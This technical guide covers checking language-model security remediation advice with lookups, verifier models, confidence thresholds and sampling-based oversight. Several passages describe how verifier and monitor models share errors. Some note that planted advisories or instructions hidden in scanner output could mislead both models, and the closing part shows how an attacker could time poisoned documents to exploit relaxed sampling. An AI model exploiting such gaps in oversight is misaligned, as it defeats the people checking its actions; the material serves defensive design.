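The server may still have other flaws, even though this alert was false. Debian's *CVE-2026-34480* page lists a different Log4j flaw as unfixed in Debian 11, with a note that the developers consider it minor and could fix it in the next upload. Debian's long-term support for version 11 was due to end in August 2026, so that upload may never come. Upgrading to a newer version of Debian is probably the lasting fix.

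### Statements that a product is not affected

A product can contain a vulnerable component without being vulnerable itself, for example because its developers removed the faulty part. Its maker can report this in a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) file, a machine-readable statement with one of four statuses: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. A "not affected" statement should include a reason, such as the vulnerable code being missing or out of an attacker's reach.

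VEX statements belong in step 4. "Not affected" and "fixed" contradict the claim that the installed version is vulnerable, if the statement covers that exact version. "Under investigation" counts as "not found". Distributors use similar labels outside VEX files. For example, Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-34480* page lists "Needs evaluation" for several releases, which does not mean those releases are safe.

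The reason is also worth checking. Debian's *CVE-2026-34477* page lists Debian's Log4j packages as not affected because the vulnerable code is "not present". It also attributes the flaw to the incomplete fix for CVE-2025-68161. That could explain the status of a package that never received a fix for CVE-2025-68161, but the archive server's package did. Apache's affected range is also wider, starting at 2.12.0, because every release from that version until 2.25.3 ignored one of the two settings that turn on the certificate check.

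Debian may have backported a better fix than Apache's first one, or its statement may be wrong for this package. The verdict should be "not found" until someone checks. An administrator can do this by turning on the disputed setting, pointing Log4j at a test server whose certificate is trusted but has the wrong name, and seeing whether Log4j refuses to connect.

Some companies now use language models to draft these statements. Siemens Healthineers, which makes medical devices, has about 1,700 products and would need around 1.7 million assessments a month. *CVE-LLM* (Ghosh, von Stockhausen and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model trained on the company's past assessments to predict whether a product is affected. The model's micro-F1 score was 0.94 in testing but 0.86 on 10,000 expert assessments after deployment. Micro-F1 equals accuracy when there are two possible answers and the model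 always gives one, so roughly one answer in seven was wrong after deployment.

The company's experts review the model's answers, but they give priority to those marked "affected", so they may take longer to correct a false "not affected". A checker should accept a VEX statement only after the maker has approved it, and should check a model's draft like any other claim.

### Combining the verdicts

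The Log4j recommendation passed eight of the nine steps. That is 89%, and a system that approved anything above 85% would install 2.15.0. The average hides the one result that matters most. Weighted confidence scores can have the same problem, so the program should apply these rules before it calculates any score:

```
if any essential claim is CONTRADICTED:        BLOCK
else if any essential claim is NOT_FOUND:      HOLD
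else if any other claim is not SUPPORTED:      correct it, then PASS
else:                                          PASS
```

A claim is essential if the action would be wrong or pointless without it. For an upgrade, all claims are normally essential except those about severity and exploitation. Those become essential if they are the reason for an unusual action, such as taking the billing server offline at noon. If the claim that attackers are using the flaw turns out to be unsupported, the upgrade may still be right, but it can wait until the evening.

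The strict rule will reject some correct recommendations. Suppose there are seven essential checks and each one wrongly blocks 1% of correct recommendations. If the errors are independent, a correct recommendation has a 0.99⁷, or about 93%, chance of passing all seven, so roughly 7% of correct recommendations will be rejected. If the program reports exactly which claim failed and which record contradicted it, a person can clear up a naming mismatch in a minute instead of repeating the whole investigation.

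"Hold" also needs a time limit and an owner. Without them, a recommendation about a serious flaw could sit in a queue because one database was offline.

### Advice with no database entry to match

No public record can settle whether to isolate a laptop or block an address. But the recommendation still contains facts that a program can check. Take "Isolate laptop FIN-22, which is sending company files to 203.0.113.80":

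- **Evidence:** Search the original logs for the events that the model cites. If the logs are complete for that period and the events aren't there, the claim is contradicted.
- **Machine:** Check which computer had the network address at the time of the event. Addresses change hands, and the laptop that has the address now may not be the one that sent the files.
- **Innocent causes:** Compare the time and destination with scheduled jobs and approved changes. This would have caught the nightly backups that a model kept flagging as suspicious at one of the companies in Thurner and colleagues' study.
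- **Destination:** Look up who owns the outside address. An attacker can rent a server from a large cloud company, so a familiar name isn't proof of safety, but it is a warning that a block could cut off services the company uses.
- **Dependencies:** Check whether other systems rely on the machine. Isolating a laptop affects one person, while isolating a domain controller could stop everyone from logging in.

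A program can also test a proposed firewall rule against last week's traffic before anyone turns it on. If the rule would have blocked 4,000 connections from paying customers, a person should review it, however suspicious the address looks. Last week's traffic won't include a job that runs once a quarter, so the rule should also expire automatically after a few hours unless someone renews it. If the recommendation is to isolate a machine, the security team needs to keep a connection to it so that they can investigate and reverse the isolation.

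If all these facts are right, the recommendation has a sound basis, but the program still can't check whether an attacker is present or whether the disruption is worthwhile. The verdict on the action therefore stays "not found", and policy has to specify who decides whether to take it.

Changes to settings fall between these cases and upgrades, because the maker may have published a workaround with conditions. For CVE-2021-45105, which can crash a program, Apache suggests replacing or removing certain patterns in the logging configuration, but warns that removing them is not enough on releases before 2.16.0 for Java 8, which still have the more serious flaws. A checker can test that condition the same way it tests a version range.

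### What to store with each verdict

Reference pages change, so a verdict can be understood later only if the program also stored what it read. For example, Apache has changed both the severity and the fixed versions it lists for CVE-2021-45046. An older edition of its security page lists 2.12.2 as the fix for Java 7, while the current page lists 2.12.3. Another edition lists 2.17.0 for Java 8, while the current page lists 2.16.0.

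A Java 7 server with 2.12.2 would therefore pass against one edition and fail against another. Without a copy of the page, nobody could tell whether the checker had made a mistake or Apache had revised its advice. An entry for the failed step in the Log4j example might look like this:

```
claim:           log4j-core 2.15.0 has no unacceptable flaw
verdict:         CONTRADICTED
reason:          CVE-2021-45046 affects [2.13.0, 2.16.0)
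source:          Apache security page, with address
retrieved:       2026-11-24 09:14:05 UTC
record_version:  hash of the saved page
rule_version:    step 6, version 3
```

The program needs to record the source's version as well as the retrieval time, because the time alone doesn't identify the edition. Most database records include the time of their last update, which can serve as the version. This needs both a date and a time because a record can change within a day. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-34477* (2026) appeared at 15:36 and changed at 17:38 the same day. For a web page with no version, the program can save a copy and calculate a hash, a short code that changes if the text changes.

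The rule version matters because the checker will change. If someone finds that step 4 has been sorting Debian versions incorrectly, the team can search for every verdict that used the faulty rule and rerun those checks. They can do the same when Apache revises a range, starting with checks on upgrades that nobody has installed yet.

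## Using a second model and a confidence score to decide what runs automatically

Lookup checks can confirm that a version exists and that policy allows an upgrade, but they can't detect that a five-step repair leaves out the restart, because no database lists every step. Some researchers therefore use language models to check advice as well as to write it. These researchers combine the results into a confidence score, and changes with a high enough score go ahead without a person's approval.

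### Retrieval, self-critique and a separate verifier

With retrieval, a program finds relevant advisories and gives them to the model before it answers. In self-critique, the model then compares its own answer with the advisories. A verifier model is a second language model that judges the first one's answer.

| Technique | Can catch or prevent | Usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Guesses about flaws newer than the model's training data | Documents that are false, outdated or absent from the collection |
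| Self-critique | Slips and omissions that a second reading reveals | Mistakes the model would make again |
| Verifier model | Some mistakes that are peculiar to the first model | Mistakes that both models make |

A false document in the collection, such as an advisory for one of the invented SQLite flaws, can defeat all three techniques.

### How ProveRAG reached 99%

*ProveRAG* (Fayyazi, Hoyos Trueba and colleagues, first released in 2024 and published in IEEE Access in December 2025) combines retrieval with self-critique. Given a CVE number, the system opens the NVD entry, the matching entry in CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of flaw), and then the pages that the NVD links to. A model summarises the relevant parts and uses the summaries to explain how an attack works and how to prevent it. The same model then compares its answer with the original pages and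 labels it accurate, fabricated or incomplete, quoting the passages it relied on.

The researchers tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on 482 critical vulnerabilities from 2024, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. The abstract reports accuracy of over 99% for attacks and 97% for mitigation, but those figures are for a variant that also used a vulnerability database from the security company Aqua. Without the database, accuracy was lower, especially for mitigation.

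| Sources given to the model | Attack explained accurately | Mitigation accurate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 6% |
| NVD, CWE and linked pages | 95% | 80% |
| The same, plus Aqua's database | 99% | 97% |

GPT-4o-mini wrote each answer and then graded it against the same sources it had used to write it. When the researchers added Aqua's database to those sources, they also used it in the grading. The 97% is therefore the share of answers that the model graded as agreeing with its sources, and some of those answers may not have fixed the flaw.

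The model marked one answer about a flaw in Canon devices as accurate. The answer correctly advised owners to update the firmware, but it also recommended using a programming language that prevents this kind of error. That advice comes from CWE, which is written for programmers, and a printer owner can't follow it. The marking was also sometimes too strict. When Fayyazi and colleagues checked results by hand, they found largely correct answers that the model had labelled fabricated or incomplete, but they don't report how many.

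Comparisons within the study are more reliable, because the same model marked every version. With raw extracts from the NVD and CWE, 54% of the mitigation answers passed. Adding extracts from the linked pages cut this to 47%, while using short summaries of all the same pages instead raised it to 79%. Extra documents can make the advice worse if the useful sentence gets lost among them.

### How the Zero-Touch system chooses its evidence

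*A Zero-Touch Vulnerability Remediation Framework* describes a system that uses a separate verifier model and can also install fixes. Its accuracy figures are more trustworthy than ProveRAG's because people marked the recommendations. The researchers tested the system on 350 scanner findings from one company, using the security team's actual repairs as the answer key. Two experts marked the recommendations independently, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

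The system retrieves documents from a collection of 4,305 entries, which it sorts into three tiers:

- **Authoritative:** the NVD, KEV and advisories from major vendors
- **Community:** GitHub advisories, shared threat reports and Exploit-DB, a public archive of attack code
- **Unverified:** blogs and forums, which the system uses only when it finds nothing better

If two sources disagree about a version, the system uses the one in the higher tier and attaches both for a reviewer. These tiers would not have kept out the false SQLite records, because the NVD published those too.

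The system searches for documents once by meaning and once by keyword, and takes the six best matches from each search. A document gets 1/(60 + rank) points from each search that finds it. The system then multiplies the total by 1.3 for an authoritative source, by 1.2 if an official patch exists, and by 1.5 if KEV or Exploit-DB records an attack in the past 30 days. The model receives the three highest-scoring documents.

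These multipliers can outweigh relevance. A document that ranks first in both searches scores 2/61, or about 0.033. One that ranks sixth in a single search scores only 1/66, or about 0.015, but all three multipliers together raise that to 0.035. A KEV entry about a similar flaw could therefore displace a community advisory about the right flaw. The researchers saw the system retrieve patches for the wrong version when the collection contained several similar vulnerabilities, though they don't trace this to the multipliers. Filtering out documents that lack the exact CVE number before ranking would prevent much of the problem.

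### A score made from four checks

After the first model writes a recommendation, the system scores it from 0 to 1:

c = 0.3 × version exists + 0.4 × evidence matches + 0.2 × action allowed + 0.1 × format valid

Each check counts as 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The version must appear in the document collection, the stated reasons must resemble the retrieved documents, the action type must be on an approved list, and the output must follow the required structure. A recommendation that scores at least 0.85 runs automatically. One that scores at least 0.60 but below 0.85 goes to a person with the recommendation already filled in, and a person handles anything lower from scratch.

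| Only check that fails | Score | Upper threshold 0.85 | Upper threshold 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | Automatic | Automatic |
| Format valid | 0.9 | Not automatic, under a separate rule | Not automatic, under the same rule |
| Action allowed | 0.8 | Human review | Automatic |
| Version exists | 0.7 | Human review | Human review |
| Evidence matches | 0.6 | Human review | Human review |

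With an upper threshold of 0.85, only a perfect score leads to automatic execution, so a simpler rule requiring all four checks to pass would have the same effect. Any upper threshold above 0.80 gives the same result. The weights only affect which of the remaining cases a person receives with a draft.

Lowering the threshold to 0.80 also lets through, to run automatically, exactly those recommendations whose only fault is that the action is not on the approved list. Such a recommendation may be entirely correct, but the organisation has not agreed to let a program carry it out. Adding up the checks treats a missing permission as a small amount of doubt, so permission should be a separate requirement that no score can offset.

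When the researchers tried the lower threshold, the share of cases sent to automation rose from 34.9% to 37.7%, or about ten more cases, and the number of changes made rose from 97 to 105. The extra changes are odd because a later safety gate also enforces an approved list and should have blocked all ten cases. Either the two lists differ or the running system didn't follow the published formula exactly.

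The share of changes the system reversed also rose, from 4.1% to 6.1%, but this is weak evidence that the extra cases were riskier. Raising the threshold to 0.90 selected the same cases as 0.85, but the reported share fell to 2.7%, so the share varies by more than a percentage point through chance alone.

The formula's weights are best stored as whole numbers. In ordinary computer arithmetic, 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.1 comes out slightly below 0.8, so the disputed cases would wrongly fall below a 0.80 threshold. With weights of 3, 4, 2 and 1 and a threshold of 8, the comparison is exact.

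Bad advice can still get a perfect score. A recommendation to upgrade log4j-core to 2.15.0 would score 1.0 because the version exists, the reasons match Apache's advisory for CVE-2021-44228, policy usually allows library upgrades, and the format is valid. But 2.15.0 still has a second critical flaw, and none of the four checks covers other flaws in the proposed version.

### How much the second model added

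The researchers tested five OpenAI models as the writer: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini and a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that they had trained further. GPT-4o was the verifier for all five, so it also checked its own output. GPT-4o-mini was the most accurate writer.

| Setup | Recommendations with a fabricated or false claim | Accuracy (GPT-4o-mini) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 23.4% | 60.0% |
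| Better prompt and retrieval | 14.6% | 80.3% |
| The same, plus the verifier | 7.8% | 82.6% |

Retrieval accounts for most of the gain in accuracy, since a better prompt alone raised accuracy by less than two percentage points. The verifier reduced the number of recommendations with a false claim by nearly half, or about 24 out of 350, but increased the number of correct ones by only about eight. It is unclear how the verifier increased that number at all, because the published procedure scores answers but has no step that rewrites them.

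Three of the four scored checks are lookups that a short program can do more reliably than a language model: whether a version is in a collection, whether an action is on a list, and whether the output has the right fields. The fourth check requires a text-similarity score above 0.7, which software can also calculate without GPT-4o. But similarity is a poor test of security advice, because "fixed in 2.12.2" and "fixed in 2.12.3" are almost identical as text.

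The largest improvements were in errors that lookups can detect. With the verifier, wrong versions fell from 8.9% to 3.2% of recommendations, and badly formatted outputs fell from 5.1% to 1.4%. The study compares the full verifier with no verifier. A third run, with the lookups but without GPT-4o, would have shown how much of the gain came from the second model.

A system with no language model also did well. It used the same retrieval method on 50 of the cases and copied the first usable instruction from the best document. It was right in 39 cases (78%) and invented nothing. With so few cases, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 65% to 87%, a range that includes the full system's 82.6%. The scanner's hints were right in 33 of the 50 cases (66%), whereas none of the five models exceeded 62% without retrieval.

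The researchers said the language model's advice was more specific than the scanner's. A scanner hint might be "Update Adobe Reader", with no version number, while the model gave target versions and commands. The extra detail saves an administrator time, but it also adds claims that could be false.

Accuracy depended heavily on the type of repair.

| Type of repair | Approximate number of cases | Accuracy |
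|---|---|---|
| Package upgrade | 200 | 88.9% |
| Service restart or redeployment | 35 | 82.9% |
| Safer configuration | 63 | 80.9% |
| Network change | 28 | 71.4% |
| Workaround or manual procedure | 24 | 54.2% |

The figure for workarounds rests on so few cases that the true value could be from about 35% to 72%. Still, the ranking makes sense, because an upgrade usually has a published answer to copy and a workaround often doesn't. The ranking also suggests starting automation with package upgrades, which are the easiest to check by lookup.

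About 40% of the remaining errors occurred because the collection lacked the right document, often for a vulnerability less than two days old. A second model that reads the same collection can't supply the missing document. Another 25% of the errors gave a version for the wrong system, such as a Debian patch for a CentOS machine, 20% left out a step, and 15% included made-up information. A verifier model is most useful for catching missing steps, since lookups rarely detect them.

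### From a high score to an installed fix

The system doesn't let the model write its own commands. For each approved recommendation, it follows a fixed sequence:

1. It chooses a prewritten script for that type of action and fills in details such as the package and version.
2. It saves a snapshot, a copy of the machine's current state.
3. It runs the script in a staging environment, which is a copy of the live setup that customers don't use.
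4. It confirms that the script finished without errors, that the services respond and that basic tests pass, all within ten minutes.
5. It scans again to confirm that the vulnerability has gone.
6. If every test passes, it repeats the change on the live system. If any test fails, it restores the snapshot and alerts a person.

The researchers tested this system for four weeks on 42 machines in the company's staging and pre-production environments. Of the 350 cases, 122 scored high enough for automatic execution. Later safety gates blocked 25 of those, 18 because of the approved list and seven because the proposed version didn't suit the installed software. The system carried out the other 97, or 28% of all cases, and rolled back four. It caused no outages or data loss, and the median time from scan to verified fix was 9.7 minutes.

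The later version gate blocked seven recommendations that had passed all four scored checks but proposed the wrong version for their machines. The score reflects whether the proposed version exists, while the gate compares that version with the installed software. An organisation that relied on the score alone would have sent all seven to staging.

Three of the four rollbacks followed temporary timeouts and one followed a minor conflict between packages. None was due to a bad patch, according to the researchers. The timeouts were false rejections, in which the system undid a sound fix and left the vulnerability open until someone tried again. The pilot is therefore good evidence that the system can restore a snapshot, which took less than three minutes, but not that its tests would detect a harmful upgrade. A team can check the tests by deploying a few deliberately broken upgrades in staging.

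The last step, on live systems, had the least testing. Changes ran automatically only in staging and container environments, and the policy required a person to approve changes to databases, login systems, payment gateways and other critical production services. The billing server would almost certainly have needed approval too. The pilot covered only 97 changes, too few to rule out rare failures.

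Rollback has limits on a server like that. If the system restores a snapshot an hour after the upgrade, it may erase every invoice saved during that hour, unless the invoices are in a separate database. Rollback also can't recall an email already sent to a customer. A ten-minute test won't reveal a fault in a job that runs only at the end of the month. Before automating an upgrade there, the team should run the month-end job in staging and practise a rollback with realistic data.

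Like the lookup checks, the second scan has to account for backported fixes and other known flaws. Otherwise it could trigger a needless rollback of a backported fix, or pass Log4j 2.15.0 because the original vulnerability is gone.

### Why two models make the same mistake

Zero-Touch justifies the second model by analogy with financial auditing, where two people have to approve a transaction. The analogy works only if the two models make different mistakes, but research on general questions shows that models often make the same ones.

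*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on one public set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Replacing both GPT models with newer ones might therefore reduce errors but make the remaining ones harder for the verifier to catch.

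The problem persists in newer models. Tieman and Markou tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). They measured how different two models are by compressing their answers together, since texts with shared patterns take up less space when compressed as a pair. They then measured how often the models gave the same wrong answers on ten other sets of questions, after subtracting the agreement expected by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the least similar 0.086, so choosing a very different model roughly halved the excess agreement.

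Forecasting gives a similar result. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among people. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But the gap between models and people suggests asking three companies' models is much less informative than asking three independent experts.

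A verifier can be useful even if it shares some of the first model's errors. Suppose a model writes 1,000 recommendations, of which 800 are right, and a verifier passes 760 of the right ones. If it also passes 40 of the 200 wrong ones, 95% of the recommendations it passes are right. If it shares more of the first model's errors and passes 120 wrong ones, the figure drops to 86%. A verifier that passed everything would be correct 80% of the time without filtering out any wrong recommendations.

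*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) calls this improvement "verifier gain", which is the accuracy of the answers that pass minus the accuracy of all the answers. The study tested 37 open models on nine kinds of task. Verification helped most when the second model came from a different family, and least when a model checked itself. Models were more likely to pass wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Self-checks may have added little partly because newer models already reread their work. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their answers, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

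Verifiers also helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with factual questions, because checking a solved sudoku is easier than solving it, while checking a fact requires knowing it. A verifier working from memory is therefore weakest on factual questions such as which release fixes a flaw, which are best answered by looking them up.

These studies mostly tested models without reference documents. A verifier given Apache's advisory only has to compare two texts, which should be easier. The Zero-Touch system gives both models the same three documents, which removes one source of shared errors but adds another, because an attacker who plants a false advisory could mislead both models at once. The researchers ran no adversarial tests, either with planted documents or with malicious instructions hidden in scanner output.

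A second verifier doesn't remove the need for a reference answer. In *RAVEN*, Jamwal, Shao and colleagues (2026) counted an AI-written repair as valid only if Claude and Gemini both approved it, and 54% passed. Both models had the correct diagnosis for each flaw, which a live system wouldn't have, and no person checked whether their verdicts were right.

### Choosing a threshold

A score of 0.85 doesn't mean a recommendation has an 85% chance of being right. Zero-Touch set its weights and thresholds using 50 separate cases, with the goal of automating at least 30% of cases with fewer than 5% rolled back. If about 17 of the 50 were automated, one rollback would have exceeded the 5% limit, so the tuning was based on very little evidence.

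A score is calibrated if it matches the observed success rate, so that 90% of the recommendations that score 0.9 are right. In the pilot, seven of the 122 recommendations with a perfect score were blocked for having the wrong version for their machine. If those blocks were correct, at most 94% of the recommendations that scored 1.0 were right. Kim and colleagues advise measuring a judge's errors against known answers for each pair of models, because a judge tends to overrate models weaker than itself, especially ones from the same company. A team that changes either the writer or the verifier therefore has to measure again.

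A model's own confidence rating needs the same treatment. A system that acted only on GPT-5's high-confidence answers in Sonatype's test would have been fairly safe but would have left almost all the decisions to people.

Once the team knows the success rate p for a type of recommendation, it can choose a threshold from the costs. Automatic execution is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × D < R

where D is the damage from a wrong change and R is the cost of a review. Suppose a review costs $50. If a wrong upgrade on a disposable test container costs $500, automation is worthwhile when p is above 90%. If a wrong upgrade on the billing server costs $50,000, p has to be above 99.9%. A success rate of 94% would be enough for the container but nowhere near enough for the server. The formula assumes that a reviewer would catch the error, so it slightly overstates the benefit of review. It also applies only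 to changes that policy allows a program to make.

A verifier model is cheap to run. The entire Zero-Touch evaluation cost about $85 in model fees, or less than two cents per recommendation. In the safest arrangement, ordinary code does the lookups, and the verifier can hold a recommendation but can't release one that a lookup has blocked. The verifier should come from a different company than the first model, search for its own evidence, and judge what lookups can't check, such as whether a step is missing or whether the advisory's conditions apply to this server.

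To test whether the verifier helps, a team can take 100 recommendations it knows are right and add one error to each of 50, such as a missing restart or a fix for the wrong Java version. It then runs the lookups, first alone and then with the verifier, and counts the false acceptances and false rejections each time. If the verifier catches no errors that the lookups missed, the team can leave it out.

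## Reducing or increasing checks as the system learns its environment

After six months of checking recommendations, an organisation usually has fewer gaps in its inventory, notes on which programs break when a library changes, and a few hundred past recommendations from the model. It may then see less need to review every upgrade by hand and rehearse each one in staging. How much of that work it can safely drop depends on what it has learned.

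### Knowing the systems and knowing the recommender

With better environment data, people have fewer questions to answer by hand. If the inventory lists every copy of log4j-core, nobody has to search the billing server for it. If a dependency map shows which programs use the library, a tester knows which ones to run after an upgrade. If a note records that last year's upgrade failed because a configuration file had moved, the team can plan for that in the next one. This data stays useful when the organisation changes its AI model.

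A longer track record shows how often the recommender (the model, its prompt and its document collection) is right. A good record can justify fewer human reviews and staging tests, but it can't establish any particular fact, because a model that has named 500 real versions in a row may still name one that doesn't exist.

| What has improved | Checks the organisation can relax | Checks it still needs |
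|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Manual searches for copies of a library | A quick query of the machine just before the change |
| Dependency map | Calls to system owners before routine changes | Staging tests for programs missing from the map |
| Notes on past failures | A fresh investigation of each familiar false alarm | A comparison of the new alarm with the old one |
| The recommender's record | Human review, staging and verifier models, on part of the work | Lookup checks and permission |

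Better data can also be a reason to check more. A team that discovers that a server runs the month-end invoices should test upgrades there more thoroughly. A SOC that has learned to ignore large transfers at two in the morning, because backups run then, may miss attackers stealing files at that hour. Any such exception should name the machine, the account and the destination, and it should expire.

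Every recommendation still needs a lookup check because the outside records keep changing. In April 2026, Apache's advisory for CVE-2026-34477 reclassified log4j-core 2.25.3 from a fixed release to a vulnerable one. A system that had always been right to recommend 2.25.3 would have been wrong the next day, even though neither the model nor the server had changed.

### When a costly check is worth it

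Human review, staging tests and rehearsed rollbacks cost money and leave the flaw open for longer. Such a check is worth doing when

p × L × d > c + w × t

The left side is the loss that the check should prevent, where p is the chance that a recommendation is still wrong after the lookups, L is the loss if someone acts on it, and d is the share of those errors that the check catches. The right side is the cost of the check, where c is the price of the check itself, w is the expected loss from each hour of delay, and t is the number of hours.

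The inputs below are illustrative. Both cases are library upgrades, and the check is a test in staging.

| Input | Billing server | Disposable test container |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error, p | 5% | 2% |
| Loss from an error, L | $50,000 | $500 |
| Share of errors caught, d | 60% | 60% |
| **Expected saving, p × L × d** | **$1,500** | **$6** |
| Price of the check, c | $400 | $40 |
| Loss per hour of delay, w | $5 | $0.25 |
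| Hours of delay, t | 24 | 8 |
| **Expected cost, c + w × t** | **$520** | **$42** |
| Decision | Test | Skip the test |

Rearranging the formula gives the error rate at which the decision would change. On the billing server, the test is worth doing until p falls below 520 / (50,000 × 0.6), or about 1.7%. On the container, p would have to rise above 14% for the test to be worth doing.

Suppose attackers then start exploiting the flaw, and the expected loss from delay on the billing server rises from $5 to $100 an hour. A 24-hour test now costs $2,800, which is more than it saves. The team could run a two-hour test instead. If that also costs $400 to run, its total cost is $600, and it is worth doing if it catches more than 24% of the errors.

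By the same formula, cheap lookups are worth keeping. If a lookup costs a tenth of a cent, causes no real delay and always prevents a particular $500 mistake, it pays for itself as long as the mistake would occur at least once in 500,000 recommendations. An organisation is unlikely to collect enough cases to show that the mistake is rarer than that.

When a recommendation goes through several costly checks, d for each check has to mean the share of errors missed by the earlier checks that this one catches. A staging test that catches 60% of all errors adds nothing if a reviewer has already caught those same errors.

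L and w are the hardest inputs to estimate, and they depend more on the business than on the model. Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti said in IT Brew's *Your AI cybersecurity scanner just found a billion vulnerabilities. Now what?* that whether to keep a person involved depends on how much risk the organisation will accept. The formula compares averages, so it suits losses that an organisation can absorb many times. If one bad change could close the business, the team should check even when checking is worse on average.

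### What a clean record proves

If each recommendation has a chance p of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of n correct recommendations in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of 299 correct recommendations in a row is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. A team that has checked 299 independent recommendations and found no errors can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%.

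| Error rate to rule out at 95% confidence | Correct cases needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1.7% (break-even on the billing server) | 172 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The team needs 299 cases without an error to show that the error rate is below 1%, or 473 cases if one of them has an error.

These numbers are large for most organisations. A team that handles ten billing-server upgrades a week would need 30 weeks to collect 299 cases and almost six years to collect 2,995, by which time it may well have replaced the model. For rare and expensive actions, a clean record is therefore unlikely ever to be long enough to justify dropping the checks.

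The pilot in *A Zero-Touch Vulnerability Remediation Framework* had no outages in 97 automatic changes, which puts the outage rate below about 3% at the same confidence. The true rate could be far lower, but 97 changes are too few to distinguish a system that never causes outages from one that causes an outage once in every 40 changes.

The cases also have to be independent. If a model recommends one Windows update for 300 laptops, the organisation has tested one piece of advice 300 times. The machines may reveal different installation problems, but if the advice is based on a false record, it is wrong for all of them. A team should count distinct decisions when it estimates how often the advice is wrong.

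A team should also count the recommendations that its checks blocked when it measures how often the model is right. If the lookups reject 20 invented versions and the remaining 280 upgrades are correct, the model was right 280 times out of 300. The 280 correct upgrades show how well the whole process works with the lookups in place, so they aren't evidence that the model would do as well without them.

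### Why one record isn't enough

Suppose a recommender has made 310 correct recommendations, 300 for test containers and ten for database servers. The combined record puts the error rate below 1%, but the ten database cases alone put it only below 26%. An organisation that used the combined figure to skip reviews of database upgrades would be relying almost entirely on evidence from containers.

Accuracy also varies by type of action. In the Zero-Touch study, it ranged from 89% for package upgrades to 54% for workarounds, so a long run of correct upgrades is weak evidence that the next workaround will be correct. The team needs a separate record for each combination of action and asset class, such as library upgrades on web servers or account lockouts for office staff.

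*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents in general. Its system gives an agent a separate level of autonomy for each skill, so the agent might act alone on one kind of task while a person still approves every output on another. Raising a level requires evidence of competence in that skill and a person's recorded approval, but the system can lower it automatically.

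Very narrow categories collect too few cases to establish a record. Having more categories also makes it more likely that one will have a clean record by chance. If a team tracks 20 categories that each have a true error rate of 1%, on average one of them will produce 299 correct cases in a row by chance. A sensible compromise is to group assets by what would happen if the change failed. Web servers that store no data can probably share a record, while a payroll database should have its own.

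### Dodge's sampling plan

A team that has reason to relax a costly check can apply it to a random sample of recommendations instead of dropping it. Factories have done this for decades. In 1943 Harold Dodge, a pioneer of statistical quality control, published a plan for inspecting a continuous stream of products, which Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, describes in two steps:

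1. Inspect every item until i items in a row have passed.
2. Then inspect only a fraction f of the items, chosen at random. As soon as one fails, return to step 1.

With q = 1 − p, the long-run share of items that the plan inspects is

F = f / (f + (1 − f)qⁱ)

If inspectors correct every error they find, the share of items with an uncorrected error is p × (1 − F), where p is the true error rate and F is the share of items checked. Suppose a team checks every recommendation until 50 in a row pass, then checks one in ten, and the true error rate is 2%. The chance of 50 passes in a row is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.364, so F is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.364). The team therefore checks about 23% of recommendations, and about 1.5% of all recommendations go ahead with an error.

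The team doesn't have to know the error rate beforehand, because the plan responds to it.

| True error rate | Share of recommendations checked | Recommendations with an uncorrected error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 12% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 23% | 1.5% |
| 4% | 46% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 96% | 0.4% |

The uncorrected share peaks at about 2.2% because a worse recommender fails so often that the plan keeps it in full checking almost all the time. At the 11% error rate for package upgrades in the Zero-Touch study, this plan would check about 97% of recommendations.

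Fifty passes in a row only put the error rate below about 6%, which does not prove that the recommender is reliable. The plan limits the damage by continuing to sample. With f = 0.1, each error has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, so on average nine errors get through before the sample catches one. That average is the same whether the recommender makes one error a day or one a month.

The team can choose f, the fraction of recommendations it checks, based on how many missed errors it can tolerate. The expected number of missed errors before a return to full checking is 1/f − 1, which is nine if the team checks one recommendation in ten and one if it checks half. If even one missed error of a certain kind would be unacceptable, the team should run that check on every recommendation. The expected number rises if the check is imperfect, so a staging test that catches 60% of errors and runs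 on one recommendation in ten would miss about 16 before it caught the first.

### Where the factory differs from the SOC

Dodge assumed that production was in statistical control, which Derman, Johns and Lieberman (1959) define in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* as a constant chance of a defect, with each item independent of the others. Security advice often meets neither condition. One false advisory can cause the same mistake on 200 servers, and the error rate can jump when a vendor changes how it numbers its releases.

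Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan limits the share of uncorrected errors even without these assumptions. According to Hryniewicz, the limit is then (1 − f) / (1 + i × f). For i = 50 and f = 0.1, this is 15%, compared with 2.2% when the assumptions hold.

To produce the 15%, an opponent would have to supply 50 correct items, wait for sampling to begin and then supply only defective ones. On average the inspector would catch the tenth defective item, so nine of every 60 items would get through. Critics have called this unrealistic because the opponent would have to know exactly what the inspector was doing, which is a fair objection in most factories. In security, an attacker who can plant documents in a retrieval collection has a reason to wait until checks become less frequent, although few attackers would know that much about the checks.

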